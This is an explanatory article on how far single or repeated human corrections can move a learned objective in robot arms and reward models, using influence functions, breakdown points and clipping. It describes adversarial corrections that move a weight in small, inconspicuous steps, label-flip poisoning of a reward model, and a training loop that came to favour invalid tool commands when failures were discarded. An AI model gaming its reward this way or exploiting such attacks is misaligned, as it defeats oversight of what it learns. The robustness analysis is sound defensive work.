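# Limiting how far a single human correction can move a learned objective

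## How a correction changes a learned objective

A learned objective is a goal that engineers leave partly open and the system fills in from what people do, including how they correct it. A correction is any act by which a person changes or rejects what the system did, such as a push on a robot arm, an edit to a text or a choice between two outputs. For example, a robot arm is carrying a cup across a desk when somebody pushes it away from a laptop, and the arm stays away from the laptop for the rest of the task. Similarly, a chatbot writes two answers, a reader picks one, and training shifts the chatbot towards answers like it.

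Learning from corrections is useful because most people cannot write their preferences down as a formula but notice at once when a robot gets them wrong. However, every correction can change what the robot does afterwards, and a correction may be wrong because the person stumbled against the arm, misread the scene or meant harm. Designers therefore limit how far any one correction can move the learned objective. Because the robot cannot know in advance which corrections deserve a large response, these limits can also restrict corrections that should have a large effect.

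### From a push to a new objective

Under impedance control, the most common way to control a robot arm near people, the arm yields like a spring while a person pushes it and returns to its planned path when the person lets go, without learning anything from the push. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues proposed that the robot instead treat the push as evidence about what its objective should be, because if someone had to intervene, the robot was probably pursuing the wrong one.

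Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, give the fuller account. A designer first picks some features, written φ, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that describe the situation at one moment (how far the cup is from the laptop, say). Each feature has a weight, and θ stands for the list of weights. The reward at that moment is the weighted sum

θ·φ = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …

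The robot adds up each feature over all the steps of a path. If Φ stands for these totals, the reward of the path is θ·Φ. The designer supplies the features, but only the person knows the right weights θ, so the robot plans the path that scores best under its estimate of them.

Then somebody pushes. The robot measures the force at one moment and spreads it smoothly along its planned path, keeping the two ends in place, which yields a bent path that stands for what the person seems to want. A harder push bends the path further. Subtracting the totals of the robot's own path from those of the corrected path gives the feature difference, ΔΦ, and the robot revises its weights by the rule

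θ ← θ + αΔΦ

where α, the step size, is a small positive number. In words: if a feature is higher along the corrected path than along the robot's own, its weight goes up in proportion, and if it is lower, its weight goes down. Features that the push left alone keep their weights. Losey and colleagues derive the rule from a prior over θ and a model of how people choose corrections, but it makes sense without the derivation. The robot then plans a new path under the new weights and carries on.

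Ten people tried the method on a real arm, according to Robohub's *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2018). They had to teach the arm to hold a cup upright, carry it closer to the table and go around a laptop. In all three tasks, they spent less effort and time pushing than with an arm that sprang back when pushed. The experimenters had shown them the desired path beforehand, so the study is good evidence only about sincere corrections from people who know what they want.

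Much of the gain from a correction comes from applying the changed weight to later situations. In a simulation by Losey and colleagues, a robot avoided a laptop unaided after four corrections, while a rival method that only changed the current path needed more. A robot that has learned to stay away from one obstacle will also swerve around the next, even if nobody has pushed it away from that one, and the effects of a bad correction carry over in the same way.

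### An arm, a cup and a laptop

Take an arm with two weights open to learning. The first, θ₁, multiplies the cup's distance from a laptop, and the second, θ₂, multiplies its height above the table. A fixed preference for short paths stops the arm from wandering off to the far side of the room. The step size is α = 0.1, and each push counts as one update. (On the real robot the update runs at every time step of contact, so a long push counts several times.)

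In an ordinary correction, a person nudges the arm a little further from the laptop without raising or lowering it. The feature difference is ΔΦ = (2, 0), so the rule adds 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 to the laptop weight and leaves the height weight unchanged.

Later, someone walking past knocks the arm hard towards the laptop and slightly upwards, giving ΔΦ = (−15, 4). The laptop weight drops by 1.5 and the height weight rises by 0.4. If the laptop weight was 1.0 before the knock, it is now −0.5. A negative weight on distance rewards paths that pass close to the laptop, so the planner will now look for them. It will also carry the cup higher.

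| Event | ΔΦ | Change in θ₁ (laptop) | Change in θ₂ (height) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary correction | (2, 0) | +0.2 | 0 |
| The accidental shove | (−15, 4) | −1.5 | +0.4 |
| Eight ordinary corrections after the shove | (16, 0) in total | +1.6 | 0 |
| Shove and repair together | (1, 4) | +0.1 | +0.4 |

Fully restoring the laptop weight takes eight ordinary corrections, because seven restore only 1.4. These corrections don't change the height weight, which stays 0.4 too high until somebody pushes the cup down.

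A knock that lasts a fraction of a second can produce a number like −15 because the method treats it as a preference about the whole path. Since features range between 0 and 1, a total of −15 means that the corrected path runs closer to the laptop over at least fifteen steps, even though the person who bumped into the arm had no opinion about any of them.

### Slips, mistakes and attacks

The update assumes, as Losey and colleagues state, that the corrected path is better by the person's own standards than the one the robot had planned. A bad correction violates this assumption for at least one feature. It can do so in three ways, which appear differently in the data.

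A slip is a hand movement the person did not intend, such as the shove. Slips are mostly unrelated to one another and, in the simplest case, have no preferred direction, so they tend to cancel. If the errors are independent and average zero, their sum grows roughly with the square root of the number of corrections, while the sound part of the corrections grows in proportion to the number itself. After a hundred corrections, the sound part is a hundred times as large as after one, and the error only about ten times. This helps with small slips but less with the shove, because a person who expects to correct an arm two or three times in a task will not make the eight corrections needed to repair it.

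A person who makes a sincere mistake does what they meant to do but still teaches the robot the wrong thing, because they have misjudged the scene or overlooked a side effect. Suppose that from one chair, the cup always looks closer to the laptop than it is. Whoever sits there will push it too far away every time, by about the same amount. These errors add up as fast as the correct part of each correction, so more corrections from the same chair only make the robot more confident in the wrong objective, whereas corrections from someone in another chair would help.

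In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) describe two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries. A person can push only one arm at a time, and pushing it clear of an obstacle moves it closer to the other arm, which squeezes the bag. A robot that treats each push as a separate event wrongly concludes that the person wants the bag squeezed, when the person pushed the arm to avoid the obstacle. Slips and mistakes can also occur together. Losey and colleagues simulated a person whose pushes scatter randomly around the right one and also drift steadily towards the person's own body. More corrections average out the scatter but not the drift.

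An attack is a correction given to move the objective where the attacker wants it. The attacker chooses the error and may know the update rule, so neither a bell curve nor a habitual bias describes the error. An attacker who wants the cup near the laptop could imitate the shove, but that would be conspicuous. Eight gentle pushes of (−2, 0) lower the laptop weight by 1.6, slightly more than the shove did, and each is exactly as large as an honest correction. Averaging does not help when the attacker always pushes the same way. A designer who wants a guarantee has to consider the worst case, given some limit on how many corrections the attacker controls. The simulated people in Losey and colleagues' experiments make random and habitual errors, but no deliberate ones.

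Whether a learned objective moves through one large update or eight small ones matters for the choice of safeguard, because a limit on the size of each update would reduce the large update but not the small ones.

### Preferences between two outputs

People usually correct a language model by comparing two outputs and picking the better one. This fits the same scheme, with the chosen output in place of the corrected path and the rejected output in place of the robot's own path. The feature difference is then the features of the chosen output minus those of the rejected one.

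What changes is the model of how people choose. Losey and colleagues assume that better corrections are exponentially more likely: the probability of a correction is proportional to e raised to the power of its reward, less a charge for the effort. Drop the charge and narrow the choice to two outputs, A and B, and the assumption turns into the Bradley–Terry model, also known as the logistic model of preference:

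P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·ΔΦ)), with ΔΦ = Φ(A) − Φ(B)

If both outputs have the same reward, the model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. If one output's reward is higher by 2, its chance is 88%, and if it is higher by 4, its chance is 98%. Under this model, people can therefore choose the output with the lower reward even when nothing has gone wrong, especially when the two rewards are close.

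To learn from a choice, the system moves the weights in the direction that makes the choice more probable. Differentiating the logarithm of the formula gives

θ ← θ + α(1 − P)ΔΦ

where P is the probability that the model gave, before the update, to the choice the person made. This is the basic update with one extra factor, 1 − P, which measures how surprising the choice was. An expected choice barely moves the weights. A choice that flatly contradicts the current estimate has a factor close to 1, and there the two rules coincide.

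In the arm example, let the weights be (1, 0), and suppose a person compares two paths that differ by (2, 0). The model gives an 88% probability that the person will pick the path further from the laptop. If they do, the laptop weight rises by about 0.024. If a careless click records the opposite choice, an error known as a label flip, the weight falls by about 0.176, and it takes seven correct records of the same comparison to bring it back. The extra factor keeps updates small when a choice matches the model's prediction, but it gives the most weight to the choices that fit worst, including flipped labels on easy comparisons.

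For language models, a neural network called a reward model usually replaces the hand-picked features. Engineers train it on many such comparisons until it gives higher scores to the outputs people chose, then use it to score new outputs. The comparisons are noisy even when everybody is honest. According to Naru News' *What is a reward model in AI?*, two hired raters in OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT study picked the same answer only about 73% of the time.

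### Two learners in use and in the laboratory

Robotics also uses the Bradley–Terry model. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) presents FERRET, a system that learns the features themselves. It builds on an earlier method in which a person moves the arm from a place where some feature is strong, such as right over the laptop, to a place where it is weak. Training with a Bradley–Terry loss then pushes the learned feature to fall steadily along the way. But a single drag changes many things at once. Pulling the arm away from a laptop may also take it away from the table's edge, lengthen its path and alter its posture, so a clean difference such as (2, 0) is simpler than what real corrections produce.

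FERRET also accepts corrections to the scene. The robot's motion stays fixed while the person moves the objects around it, so any change in the person's verdict must come from the object that moved. Ngui and colleagues tested this with a cup standing next to the laptop. When the person could only drag the arm, none of the models they compared learned that the laptop was what mattered. When the traces moved the laptop instead, one version of FERRET learned a feature close to the true one. The researchers generated the traces themselves, so it is unclear how well ordinary users would do.

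The code editor Cursor has trained its language models on what users do with the models' output. (Cursor has been called Grok Build since 30 November 2026, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Cursor wird Grok Build*.) *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes this training for Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In the paper's simplified example, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing none, so showing a suggestion has a positive expected reward only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

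*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar loop for training Composer, Cursor's coding agent. Daily Dose of Data Science dates the account to March 2026. Cursor put a version of the model in front of users, turned their responses into rewards, adjusted the model's weights, tested the result for regressions and released it, as often as every five hours. Four years earlier, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Bai and colleagues (2022), described weekly updates. Neither of Cursor's accounts mentions a separate estimate of what users want, like the arm's θ; users' responses enter training directly as rewards.

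Discarding bad feedback can itself change what a model learns, as Cursor found when training Composer. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model sent a tool an invalid command. Training then favoured invalid commands on tasks where Composer was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward. The engineers had to put those examples back and count them as failures.

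The arm and the editor learn from very different amounts of feedback. The arm gets a handful of pushes from one person, so it has to learn from each one. Composer's makers say its signal is so noisy that they need large batches to see any progress, and a single user's rejection is lost among billions of tokens from other people's interactions. A single mistaken response is therefore nearly harmless, but that doesn't show what happens when many users err in the same direction, and the makers don't give a figure in their account for how far one user's responses can move a new version.

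## Measuring the influence of one correction

In the late 1960s, the statistician Frank Hampel devised a way to calculate how far a single data point can move an estimate. The same calculation works for a learned objective if we treat the correction as the data point and the weights θ as the estimate.

### One wild number

Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, went back to ten measurements that textbooks had long used as an example of well-behaved data. Each measurement is the difference in how much two sleeping drugs prolonged sleep. Nine of them lie fairly close together (1.3 twice, and 0.0, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.8 and 2.4 once each), but the tenth, 4.6, is far from the rest. Suppose the first nine have already been recorded, and the tenth is entered either correctly, with its decimal point misplaced, or with both a misplaced decimal point and a minus sign.

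| Tenth number | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.30 |
| 4.6 | 1.58 | 1.30 |
| 46 | 5.72 | 1.30 |
| −46 | −3.48 | 1.25 |

If nine of ten numbers are fixed, changing the tenth can move the mean by any amount but hardly moves the median, which depends only on how many numbers lie on either side of it.

Adding one point moves an estimate more in a small sample than in a large one, so statisticians multiply the change by the new number of points to compare samples. For the mean of these nine numbers, adding a tenth number x gives a result of x − 1.24, which grows without limit as x does. For the median, a tenth number causes a change of at most 0.05, or 0.5 after multiplying by 10.

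Hampel's influence function is the same quantity for a whole distribution F instead of a sample:

IF(x) = lim (ε → 0) [θ̂((1 − ε)F + εδₓ) − θ̂(F)] / ε

Here θ̂(F) is the estimate that F produces, and δₓ is a distribution with all its weight on the value x. In words: replace a tiny share ε of the data with the value x, see how far the estimate moves, and divide by ε. In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974), Hampel treats it as essentially the first derivative of the estimate. The largest size it reaches for any x is the gross-error sensitivity, which measures the worst that a single bad value can do. If that number is finite, the estimate has bounded influence. (How many bad values it takes to ruin an estimate is a separate question, which its breakdown point answers.)

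The lecture notes *Estimates Viewed as Functionals* calculate the influence of a single value x on the mean and median for a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The influence is x itself on the mean and about ±1.25 on the median, however large x is. Adding x to n other points moves the estimate by roughly that influence divided by n + 1. If the hundredth measurement is 50 after 99 ordinary ones, the mean moves by about 0.5 and the median by about 0.0125.

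The median limits the influence of extreme values, but it is more sensitive than the mean to ordinary ones. A value of 0.5, which is ordinary on this curve, has an influence of 0.5 on the mean and 1.25 on the median. In large samples, the variance of an estimate is the average squared influence divided by the sample size. That average is 1 for the mean and 1.57 for the median, so on clean data the median needs about 57% more measurements for the same precision.

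### Three update rules

The influence of a correction on a learned objective is the length of the change it makes to the weights. The length ‖v‖ of a list of numbers v is the square root of the sum of their squares.

The basic update adds αΔΦ to the weights, so its influence is α‖ΔΦ‖. A correction with twice the feature difference moves the objective twice as far, and nothing in the formula stops this growth. The only limit comes from the features. If each lies between 0 and 1 at every step and a path has T steps, no feature total can change by more than T. With N features, ‖ΔΦ‖ can then be at most T√N, and the gross-error sensitivity of one update is

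αT√N

For a path of 50 steps, two features and a step size of 0.1, one update can move the weights by at most about 7.1. The ordinary correction (2, 0) moves them by 0.2, so the worst possible correction moves them as far as 35 ordinary ones. The accidental shove (−15, 4) moved them by about 1.55, less than a quarter of the limit. A long push triggers several updates, and the limit applies to each one separately.

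In their first user study, Losey and colleagues scaled the feature total for the whole path to lie between 0 and 1, which removes T from the formula. This makes the limit look far tighter, but it also shrinks the influence of ordinary corrections by the same factor. If the designer then raises the step size to keep the arm responsive to people, the worst case rises too. A limit on influence is therefore informative only when compared with the influence of a typical genuine correction.

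Squared error is the standard loss for learning from numbers. Suppose that the person also says how much better the corrected path is, as a score y. The current weights predict a score of θ·ΔΦ, and the gap between the two is the residual. The update is

θ ← θ + α(y − θ·ΔΦ)ΔΦ

and its influence is α times the size of the residual times ‖ΔΦ‖. Someone who types 100 instead of 10 can move the weights a long way even with a tiny push.

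The logistic rule for choices between two outputs multiplies αΔΦ by the surprise factor 1 − P = σ(−margin), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The margin, θ·ΔΦ, is the score of the person's choice minus the score of the other output under the current weights. The surprise factor never exceeds 1, however strongly the choice contradicts those weights, so the influence is at most α‖ΔΦ‖. The influence can still be large when ΔΦ is large, and its worst case over all corrections is αT√N, the same as for the basic update.

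### Surprise and leverage

A correction can be influential because it contradicts what the robot has learned, or because its features differ a lot from those of the robot's own behaviour. The second effect is a form of leverage. The table separates the two effects for corrections that push the cup towards the laptop, with α = 0.1, a height weight of zero and, for squared error, a stated improvement of 1. The last three columns give the drop in the laptop weight.

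| Laptop weight before | ΔΦ | Basic | Squared error | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−2, 0) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 1 | (−2, 0) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| 5 | (−2, 0) | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.20 |
| 0 | (−20, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | (−20, 0) | 2.0 | 42 | 2.00 |

In the first three rows, the push stays the same while the robot becomes more convinced that it should avoid the laptop, so only the surprise grows. The basic update doesn't depend on surprise. Under squared error the drop becomes eleven times as large, and under the logistic rule it levels off at 0.2. Between the first row and the fourth, only the feature difference grows, and all three updates become ten times as large.

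In the last row, the laptop weight falls from 1 to −41 under squared error because the large feature difference enters the update twice, once in the residual and once as a multiplier. A designer who uses this rule has to choose a step size small enough for the largest feature difference the robot will meet, or a single update can overshoot by far.

The logistic rule limits how far a choice can move a weight it agrees with, but not one it disagrees with, which the table doesn't show. If the laptop weight is 1 and a choice agrees with it, the weight can rise by at most 0.028, however large the feature difference is, because a large difference also makes the choice easy to predict. Leverage is therefore dangerous mainly when combined with disagreement. The shove combines the two, and its surprise factor is almost 1, so the logistic rule would have moved the weights as far as the basic update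 did.

Hampel noticed the same structure when fitting lines to data. The influence of an observation is its residual multiplied by what he called the influence of position, so limiting residuals alone is not enough to limit influence. In one of his examples, a series of modern astronomical observations is combined with a single observation from antiquity, which lies so far from the others that it largely determines the slope of the line. The old observation may be the most valuable point in the series or worthless, and we cannot tell which from the other points.

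A correction can also have high leverage because few earlier corrections concerned the same feature. Suppose a robot refits its weights by least squares to all the corrections it has received. A hundred of them concern only the laptop and one concerns only height, all with feature differences of length 1. A new laptop correction with a residual of 1 moves the laptop weight by 1/101. A new height correction with the same residual moves the height weight by 1/2, about fifty times as far, because the fit averages it with only one earlier correction. With a constant step size, the online rules above do not have this kind of leverage, because their updates do not depend on how many corrections a weight has already had.

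For models that train on a fixed dataset, the influence function covers both effects. The influence of one comparison is −H⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of its loss and H is the curvature of the average loss over all the data, which is high in directions that the data constrain tightly. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimated this for a reward model based on the language model Llama-3-8B. They took 15,000 human comparisons, flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers, and estimated how much each label worsened the model's performance on a separate set of trusted comparisons. This identified the flipped labels better than GPT-4o or standard outlier detectors did. Human annotators also checked 100 comparisons that the method had flagged in the original data, and judged 47 mislabelled. So harmful influence is a useful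 warning sign, but automatically deleting the flagged comparisons would have removed slightly more sound labels than bad ones.

Leverage also appears in language reward models, which replace hand-picked features with a vector that the network computes for each answer. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) showed in *When Distance Distracts* that the gradient's length in the final scoring layer is exactly the surprise factor times the distance between the two answers' vectors. When they grouped pairs of answers by how wrong the model was, the gradients within each group still grew with distance. The vectors for a refusal and a harmful reply are far apart, so comparing them produces a large update. The model learns little from comparing two programs that differ by one bug, even if it prefers the broken one, because their vectors are close together.

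To test whether this leverage was useful, Xie and colleagues divided each update by the distance between the pair's two answers, measured relative to a running average. Accuracy on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, rose from 75.4% to 80.7% for one small model and from 71.7% to 76.9% for another, while the overall averages rose by less than two points. For reasoning at least, the extra influence of distant pairs seems to have been mostly unhelpful. The experiment didn't test resistance to bad labels, and one drawback of the change is that it gives a flipped label on two nearly identical answers more influence than before.

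### From one point to a whole path

When a person corrects a robot arm by pushing it, how much the push influences the learned objective depends partly on how the designer extends the correction from the one point the person moved to the rest of the path. *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections* (Zhang and Dragan, 2018) looks for the path that differs least from the original while passing through the corrected point and keeping the same endpoints. The resulting path depends on how one measures the size of a change.

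If change is measured as ordinary distance, summed over the points of the path, the smallest change moves only the corrected point and leaves a sharp spike. If it is measured as the change in velocity along the path, the smallest change is tent-shaped, with the corrected point moving by the full amount and the shift shrinking in a straight line to zero at each end. Losey and colleagues used the velocity measure in their experiments. Zhang and Dragan also describe a bell-shaped version whose width the designer can set.

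On a path of 50 steps, the shifts in the tent add up to 25 times the shift of the corrected point alone. If the laptop feature changes in proportion to the shift, the push behind the ordinary correction (2, 0) raised that feature by only 0.08 at the corrected point. The shove lowered it by 0.6 at that point, which added up to −15 over the tent. The shove reduced the laptop weight by 1.5 with the tent, but would have reduced it by 0.06 with the spike.

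The spike is a weaker safeguard than it seems because it shrinks the shove and the ordinary correction by the same factor of 25, so the shove still has seven and a half times the effect. Zhang and Dragan tuned the step size separately for each measure and found that wider shapes needed smaller steps because they changed the weights more. Such tuning evens out much of the difference in size.

It does not change which features a correction affects. A wide tent moves parts of the path that the person never touched, and if those parts pass other objects, the robot also updates its weights for those objects. In Zhang and Dragan's simulations, wide shapes worked best in simple scenes with few objects. In cluttered scenes, they more often caused wrong updates to other features, and narrow shapes worked better.

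The researchers also asked 26 people to teach a real robot arm to keep a cup low, over the table and away from a laptop, with up to five corrections per method. The velocity measure led to clearly better paths in one of two scenes and slightly better ones in the other. Participants said the tent matched what they had in mind better than the spike. So spreading a push along the path usually helps when the push is deliberate. However, the participants had seen the ideal path beforehand, and the experiment did not include accidental pushes, for which a wide spread is a disadvantage.

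The size of a push is a doubtful source of information. In *Learning From Human Directional Corrections*, Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2022) argue that people have to choose the size of each correction carefully, and that methods that learn from size easily lead to overcorrection. Their method uses only the direction, so a hard push counts the same as a light one in the same direction.

### The jump and what remains of it

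A robot that learns while it works needs two measures of a correction's influence. The first is how far the weights jump when the correction is made, which matters if the arm is about to hit something. The second is how much of that jump remains k updates later.

Suppose someone bumps one of two identical robot arms, and both arms then receive the same corrections. Under the basic update, each correction adds the same αΔΦ to both sets of weights, so the gap between them never changes. If the bump lowered one arm's laptop weight by 1.5, that weight will still be 1.5 lower than the other arm's after a thousand updates.

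Now suppose that each correction points to a value y for the laptop weight, and the arms use a residual-based rule with a fixed step η:

θ ← θ + η(y − θ)

Both arms move a fraction η of the way towards the same y. Subtracting one update from the other shows that the gap shrinks by a factor of 1 − η each time, so after k updates, a share of

(1 − η)^k

is left. With η = 0.1, the gap of 1.5 is down to about 0.52 after ten updates and 0.15 after 22. Good corrections fade at the same rate, so the rule will also gradually lose a lesson that nobody repeats.

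With several features, a correction under the squared-error rule multiplies the gap in the direction of its feature difference ΔΦ by 1 − α‖ΔΦ‖² and leaves the rest unchanged. With α = 0.1, each correction of (2, 0) removes 40% of the remaining laptop error and none of the height error. Small errors also fade under the logistic rule, but more slowly as the model becomes more confident. When the model gives the person's choice a probability of 88%, a choice between paths that differ by (2, 0) removes only about 4% of a small error in the laptop weight.

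In practice, the two arms would stop receiving the same corrections, because people would notice one of them steering towards laptops and push it back. Under the basic update, only these extra corrections remove the errors. Losey and colleagues measured the extra work using a simulated person whose pushes drift towards the person's own body. Under the basic update, this person had to correct the robot in 5.24 time steps on average, partly to undo what it had wrongly learned, compared with 3.56 under a rule that changed only one weight at a time.

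Large models pose the same problem on a bigger scale. One way to define an example's lasting influence is to remove it from a single update, repeat the rest of the training exactly, and compare the final models. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that under this definition, the same example can have a different influence early in training than late. The classical influence function cannot capture this difference because it depends only on the final state of the model. Repeating the training for every example would take far too much computation, so researchers approximate the result by following a tiny change in an example's weight through the later updates, as *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) describes.

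When a model's behaviour determines what data comes next, even an exact rerun on the same later data misses part of a correction's influence. *RL-IF* (2026), which estimates influence in online reinforcement learning, therefore separates two effects of an example. The optimisation effect is the change the example causes in later updates on given data, like the constant or shrinking gap between the two arms. The sampling effect is the change it causes in which data the system later collects.

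For a robot arm, the sampling effect can either repair an error or preserve it. An arm that has wrongly learned to move toward laptops will soon be near one, where somebody is likely to push it away. If a bump has instead taught the arm to avoid a harmless part of the table, it may take a slightly longer route. Nobody has much reason to correct that, so the error can last even under a rule that would let later corrections remove it.

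## How many bad corrections it takes to break the learner

Several bad corrections together can ruin an estimate that no single one could move far. The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of bad data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far or make it useless. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, trace the idea to Hampel's work of 1968, and its simplest version to Donoho and Huber in the early 1980s. In that version, k of n numbers are replaced with arbitrary values, and the breakdown point is k/n for the smallest k that can move the estimate arbitrarily far.

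Changing one of Hampel's ten sleep measurements can move their mean to any value, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/10. With n measurements, the breakdown point is 1/n, which approaches 0 as n grows.

It takes many more bad values to break the median. Replacing the four smallest measurements with a million each moves it only from 1.3 to 3.5, because six genuine measurements remain and the median still lies among them. A fifth replacement moves it to about 500,000, so the median's breakdown point is one half.

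No estimate that shifts along with the data can do better. Suppose five of the ten numbers lie near 1 and five near 1,001. Either group could be genuine, and an estimate close to one group is about 1,000 off if the other is genuine.

An estimate of spread can also break by collapsing to zero. The median absolute deviation, which statisticians often use to decide what counts as an outlier, is the median distance of the numbers from their median. Davies and Gather give a sample of eleven numbers, five of which are 1.3. Changing a sixth to 1.3 makes the median absolute deviation zero, so one change in eleven breaks it. A learner that rejected everything more than three median absolute deviations from the median would then reject every value except 1.3.

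### Why bounded influence is not enough

The influence function describes the effect of a vanishingly small share of bad data, so bounding it doesn't necessarily limit the effect of a larger share. Suppose an analyst drops the highest and lowest of ten numbers and averages the other eight. One wild number does little harm, because the analyst drops it. If two numbers are wild in the same direction, one stays in the average and can move it by any amount. The breakdown point is therefore only 2/10, even though the influence of a single number is bounded.

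For a single weight, bounding the influence of each data point can be enough to achieve a breakdown point of one half. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, proved this for a broad class of estimates in which each point's pull is bounded, is equally strong in both directions and never weakens as the point moves further out.

Several weights are harder to protect than one. Davies and Gather describe three data points at the corners of an equilateral triangle. By symmetry, any estimate that does not depend on the choice of axes and units must lie at the centre. If someone drags one corner away, the new triangle is equivalent to the old one measured with different axes and units, so the estimate must lie at the new centre. The centre moves a third as far as the corner, so one bad point in three can move the estimate any distance.

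With d features, the same argument gives a limit of 1/(d + 1) for the least favourable samples, or 10% with nine features. Other samples have higher limits, but Donoho and Gasko (1992), in *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness*, found that the breakdown points of various estimates that reject apparent outliers and average the rest never exceed 1/(d + 1).

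### Where a clipped learner settles

A robot that learns while it works never has a finished sample, but we can calculate where its estimate settles. Take the fixed-step rule again, which moves a weight a fraction η of the way towards the value y that each correction points to. The designer now clips the gap between y and the current estimate, so that it counts as at most B in either direction:

θ ← θ + η·clip(y − θ)

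All honest corrections point to the right value, θ*. A fraction ε of the corrections comes from an attacker who always pushes upwards as hard as the clipping allows. While θ is within B of θ*, the average change per correction is

η[(1 − ε)(θ* − θ) + εB]

The honest corrections pull harder the further θ strays, while the attacker's pull stays the same. The two balance when

θ − θ* = εB / (1 − ε)

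The bias is 0.25B at ε = 0.2 and about 0.67B at ε = 0.4. At ε = 0.5 it reaches B, the point where clipping stops the honest pull from growing. When ε is above 0.5, the honest corrections pull back with an average strength of at most (1 − ε)B, which is less than the attacker's εB. The estimate therefore climbs by an average of at least η(2ε − 1)B per correction for as long as the attack lasts.

Without clipping, an attacker who controls a fraction ε of the corrections can point them to a value M above the right one, which biases the estimate by εM. M can be as large as the attacker likes, so even a tiny ε can make the bias arbitrarily large. If one correction in a hundred points 1,000 too high, the estimate ends up 10 too high.

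A learner below its breakdown point can still be dangerous. Suppose the correct laptop weight is 1, and an attacker who supplies 40% of the corrections pushes the learned weight down. If B = 1, the learned weight settles at about 0.33, and the arm still avoids laptops, though less strongly. If B = 3, it settles at −1, and the arm steers towards them. Neither learner has broken down in the statistical sense, because the bias is finite in both cases.

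Lowering B reduces the bias only up to a point, because honest people don't all favor the same value. Suppose their values are spread evenly from θ* − W to θ* + W. Once B is small enough, the bias is εW/(1 − ε), which no longer depends on B. The attacker is then exploiting the disagreement among honest people, and a tighter clip weakens the honest corrections as much as the bad ones.

*Robust Stochastic Optimization via Gradient Quantile Clipping* (Merad and Gaïffas, 2023) proves a similar result for many weights at once. The proof assumes that each correction is bad with a fixed probability below one half, and that the bad ones may depend on the current estimate. If the designer bases the clipping threshold on the usual size of honest updates, the estimate settles into a region around the right answer. A smaller step size reduces the scatter within that region but cannot remove the error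 from bad corrections. The proof also requires the bad share to be small relative to how evenly the data constrain the weights, so the tolerable share can be far below one half.

### Runs of bad corrections

Merad and Gaïffas assume that bad corrections arrive independently of one another. On a real robot they are likely to cluster, because one careless visitor may push the arm many times in an afternoon. With a fixed step size, m bad corrections in a row can move the weight by up to

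mηB

whatever came before. If η = 0.1 and B = 1, ten in a row can take the laptop weight from 1 to 0. This is as true after ten thousand honest corrections as after ten, although in the longer history the bad ones make up less than 0.1% of the total. The median of all the values that people had pointed to would hardly change.

If a fifth of the corrections were bad and they arrived independently, a run of ten bad ones would occur about once in 12 million corrections, but the visitor can produce one in a few minutes. For a fixed-step learner, we therefore need to measure the shortest run of bad corrections that can do harm, as well as the breakdown point. If changing the weight by D would be dangerous, that run is D/(ηB) corrections long, rounded up, which is ten for the arm above with D = 1.

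### How a preference model breaks

A few bad corrections can shrink the feature weights to practically zero in learners that fit a logistic model to choices between two outputs. Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002), in *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator in the Logistic Regression*, proved that two well-placed added outliers per feature are always enough to do this to the standard logistic fit. For an arm with two features, that means four bad data points, even among 10,000 good ones. The breakdown point, which is the share of bad data needed to break the fit, therefore goes to zero as the dataset grows. They also proved that a given number of added outliers can never make the weights arbitrarily large, whereas a single one can in linear regression.

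If the model has a clear preference and one choice with a huge feature difference contradicts it, the loss on that choice is enormous. The fit lowers the total loss most by shrinking the learned weights toward zero, which makes the model less confident about every choice. Moving the weights far past zero would not help, because the model would then contradict the honest choices.

Suppose people have compared 100 pairs of paths whose laptop feature differs by 2, and in 88 of them they chose the path further from the laptop. The fitted laptop weight is about 1. The table shows the effect of adding one more comparison in which the person chooses the path closer to the laptop.

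| Feature difference of the contrary choice | Fitted laptop weight | Probability that the model gives to the safer path in an ordinary pair |
|---|---|---|
| No contrary choice added | 1.00 | 88% |
| 2 | 0.96 | 87% |
| 20 | 0.63 | 78% |
| 50 | 0.27 | 63% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 51% |
| 200 | 0.00 | 50% |

On a path of 50 steps, the feature difference is at most 50, so one contrary choice cannot erase the preference. Two contrary choices that each have a difference of 50 can erase it, because they reduce the weight to 0.02.

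Croux and colleagues found the same pattern in a medical dataset of 39 observations relating the constriction of blood vessels in the skin to the volume and speed of a breath. Adding a single extreme point that contradicted the trend reduced the share of observations the model classified correctly to close to 50%, no better than guessing. An equally extreme point that agreed with the trend left the fit almost unchanged.

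A breakdown that shrinks the weights to zero is hard to spot. Croux and colleagues point out that the standard errors give no warning of it. When weights explode instead, their standard errors explode too, which warns the analyst.

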